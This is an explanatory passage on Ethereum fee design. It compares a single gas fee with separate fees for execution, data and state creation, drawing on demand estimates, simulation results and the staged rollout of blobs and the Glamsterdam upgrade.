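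The comparison changes while prices are still adjusting, because a set of prices hasn't settled until the slowest one has. Suppose a price settles in 10 blocks four times out of five and in 60 blocks otherwise, so the average wait is 20 blocks. With three such prices, each independent of the others, there is a 49% chance that at least one takes 60 blocks, and the average wait rises to 34. Kiayias and colleagues show that with many resources and a wide enough spread of settling times, the wait can be about three times as long as with one price. Their result assumes that the use of each resource depends only on its own price.

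Choosing the most profitable transactions for an overfull block also gets harder with each added resource. The paper concludes that multidimensional pricing "may introduce more problems than it solves", and proposes two or three combined units, or one unit whose weights change about once a day. But it doesn't estimate how much value a chain loses while its prices settle, so a designer can't tell from its theorems whether the loss from slower adjustment outweighs the gain.

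### Why one fee can't keep up with three resources

Wu and colleagues used Ethereum data to test the choice between one price for all resources and one for each. They divided use of the chain into execution (computation and access to existing state), data (the bytes nodes must send one another) and state creation. One of the researchers, Maria Inês Silva of the Ethereum Foundation, also helped write the Glamsterdam state meter and the current proposal for separate fees.

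To estimate how demand for each responds to its price, they used the three occasions in 2025 when Ethereum raised its gas limit and the fee fell. They compared the 35 days before each increase with the 35 days after it, leaving out the days closest to the change. In the table, a response of 0.3 means that use rises by about 0.3% when the fee falls by 1%:

| Increase in the gas limit | Execution | Data | State |
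|---|---|---|---|
| February, 30 to 36 million | 0.011 | 0.128 | 0.322 |
| July, 36 to 45 million | 0.223 | 0.323 | 0.339 |
| Estimate from these two | 0.121 | 0.229 | 0.335 |
| November, 45 to 60 million (left out) | 0.180 | 0.086 | 0.413 |

By these estimates, halving the fee raises execution by about 9%, data by 17% and state creation by 26%. The estimates are rough because they rest on two events with no comparison group, the fee had already started to fall before the February increase, and the two figures for execution are far apart. The order is more reliable, since state creation was also the most responsive and execution the least with windows of 21, 60 and 75 days.

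Cheap gas therefore attracts state creation first. Wu and colleagues show the effect with a toy example in which execution and state each have a target of 2 gas per block. At a price of *p* per unit, users want *p*^(−1/4) units of execution, which count as 1 gas each, and *p*^(−1/2) units of state, which count as 4 gas each. State fills its target at a base fee of 1, but execution would need a fee of 1/16. Demand for state keeps a single fee at 1, so execution runs at half its target. Setting a separate fee for each resource lets both reach their targets.

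Changing how gas is metered can achieve the same result with one fee. If each unit of state counts for 16 times as much gas, and the allowance for state gas is also 16 times as large, a fee of 1/16 charges users of state the same amount as before. Both targets then fill at that fee. Ethereum developers have drafted a proposal that works this way.

The alignment lasts only as long as the mix of demand stays the same. Suppose, in the realigned example, demand for execution is 20% above normal on the first day and demand for state is 20% above normal on the second. On the first day the fee must double to bring execution back to its target, which cuts state to 69% of its target. On the second day the fee is 44% above normal, which cuts execution to 91%. Because the fee follows whichever resource is busier, the use lost on one day is not made up on the other. Over the two days execution averages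 96% of its target and state 85%, while separate fees would keep both at 100%.

### What the simulations found

Wu and colleagues then ran each mechanism through 32 simulated weeks, with demand patterns from April and May 2026 and much larger blocks than today's. Nodes have nine seconds to receive and process a block, so more time for sending data leaves less for execution. The results below are for 3.5 seconds of sending time. Ethereum's goal is for state to grow by 120 GiB a year, and a block counts as near a limit if it uses at least 98% of any limit:

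| Mechanism | Execution per block (million gas) | State growth (GiB a year) | Blocks near a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fee, state meter as in Glamsterdam | 87.9 | 349 | 8.7% |
| One fee, heavier state meter | 70.2 | 122 | 9.0% |
| One fee, aligned meters | 177.9 | 86 | 4.1% |
| Separate fees, cautious targets | 198.1 | 120 | 2.4% |
| Separate fees, highest throughput | 263.6 | 120 | 16.6% |

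With cautious targets, separate fees allowed 11% more execution than one fee with aligned meters. Wu and colleagues tried five ways of dividing the nine seconds, and the advantage ranged from 4% to 34%. A higher target and a finer update rule raised execution under the single fee to 244.2 million gas, but 39% of blocks were then near a limit.

Aligning the meters accounted for 63% to 94% of the total gain in execution over the heavier state meter, which also has a target of 120 GiB a year. The share depended on the sending time, and separate fees with cautious targets provided the rest. So a designer who has to keep one price can still recover much of the lost capacity by recalibrating the common unit.

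But that calibration requires a good forecast of demand. When Wu and colleagues kept the meters fixed but used the price responses from the other time windows, execution and data together reached only 64% to 81% of their target, even with constant demand. To realign the meters, developers would have needed to change the scale for state by a factor of 5 to 44. Separate fees adjust to such errors automatically, though the designer still has to choose a target for each resource.

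The 4% to 34% probably somewhat overstates the advantage of separate fees, because Wu and colleagues chose the targets using the same simulated weeks they used to compare the mechanisms. They also assume that fees can attract far more use than Ethereum has today, including up to nine times as much execution. With the price responses from the 60- and 75-day windows, fees can attract less extra execution, and the advantage shrinks to between 10 and 32 million gas per block, though it remains in every version they tried.

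A harder problem is that the model assumes demand for each resource doesn't depend on the prices of the others. The gas-limit increases lowered the price of everything, so they can't show how users respond when only one price changes. If state became expensive, some programs might recompute results instead of storing them, which would raise demand for execution. Users who need both might give up on the transaction.

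The November figures may reflect such switching. Wu and colleagues left that month out because it overlapped with an increase in blob capacity, and the response of ordinary data was unusually low, at 0.086. They suggest that some of the data had moved to blobs because blobs were cheaper. If so, users do move between separately priced resources, and a model that assumes independent demand would miss this.

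### Execution that creates data

Even with separate prices, resources depend on each other when using one creates a need for another. Starting with Ethereum's Glamsterdam upgrade, each block will include a list of the accounts and stored values that its transactions touch, so that nodes can process many transactions in parallel. Nodes have to send this list along with the block, so execution adds to the data they send. Wu and colleagues attribute 89% of the list to execution and the rest to state creation.

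Under separate fees, a user therefore pays for execution twice, once through the execution fee and once through the data fee. In the toy example, suppose each unit of execution creates 1/4 gas of data and the data fee is 1. Even with an execution fee of zero, a unit of execution costs 1/4. At that price users want only about 1.41 units, or 71% of the target.

The simulations show the same effect on a larger scale. With an execution target of 275 million gas and a data limit of 90 million, execution depended heavily on the data target:

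| Data target (million gas) | Execution, as a share of its target |
|---|---|
| 22.5 | 54% |
| 67.5 | 91% |
| 80 | 82% |

With the lowest data target, the data fee was so high that there was too little execution, even though the execution fee fell to its minimum in 95% of blocks. With the highest target, the data fee was low, but 59% of blocks reached the data limit and had to leave out execution along with the data it would have created. The execution limit almost never constrained blocks. Allowing more time for sending data helped until too little time was left for execution.

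Execution is like an A task, which needs two resources and has to pay for both. If data is scarce, some execution capacity should stay idle, so idle capacity isn't a fault in separate prices. But the designer has to set the targets together, because extra capacity for one resource may be useless without more of another. Resources are linked in a similar way in systems of language-model agents, since the tokens one agent writes are often tokens the next agent has to read.

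### Ethereum's change in stages

Ethereum first priced a resource separately in the spring of 2024, when it introduced blobs of data with their own fee, target and limit. The main users are rollups, which process transactions elsewhere and post the data to Ethereum. Data posted in blobs no longer competes with execution for gas. Users state a maximum price for gas and another for blobs, but offer a tip only per unit of gas. Lavee and colleagues think this hybrid may have the drawbacks of both ways of bidding.

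A separate limit has made it easier to expand one resource at a time. The Fusaka upgrade of 3 December 2025 introduced small follow-up upgrades that change only the blob target, the blob limit and how fast the blob fee adjusts (Ethereum Foundation, *Protocol Announcements*). Node operators needed only one software update for Fusaka and the first two follow-up upgrades, as the Ethereum Foundation (2025) explained beforehand. Ethereum has run the two fees side by side for more than two years. This record can't show how much of the benefit comes from the second price, because Ethereum introduced that price together with a new and cheaper way to post data.

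Glamsterdam, the next stage, adds a second meter but no additional price. It should make a gas limit of 200 million feasible, though The Defiant notes that validators, who run the nodes that approve blocks, set the limit themselves. Developers set the state meter at 1,530 gas per byte so that state would grow by 120 GiB a year with a target of 75 million gas. A limit of 200 million means a target of 100 million, and if state creation fills it, state will grow by 160 GiB a year. The meter will therefore need adjusting at that limit, and a separate proposal would recalibrate it for larger blocks.

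Even this partial change has been disruptive. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) warned developers that wallets and other tools assuming a fixed maximum gas limit will stop working until updated. Glamsterdam went live on Sepolia, a public test network, on 6 October 2026. Four days before its planned start on a second test network, Hoodi, the Foundation postponed it to investigate how the new state meter would affect programs already on the chain. Chowdhary (2026), in *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15*, reports that the security reviews found about 200 issues, none critical, and that developers decided on 26 November to go ahead without changes. The Hoodi test is due on 15 December, and the main network has no date yet.

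Separate fees for execution, data and state remain a proposal. They would require changes to the gas limits of individual transactions, to how programs track their gas, and to the tools that estimate fees for users. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the burden of these changes is still unknown, so it can't yet be compared with their estimate of 4% to 34% more execution.
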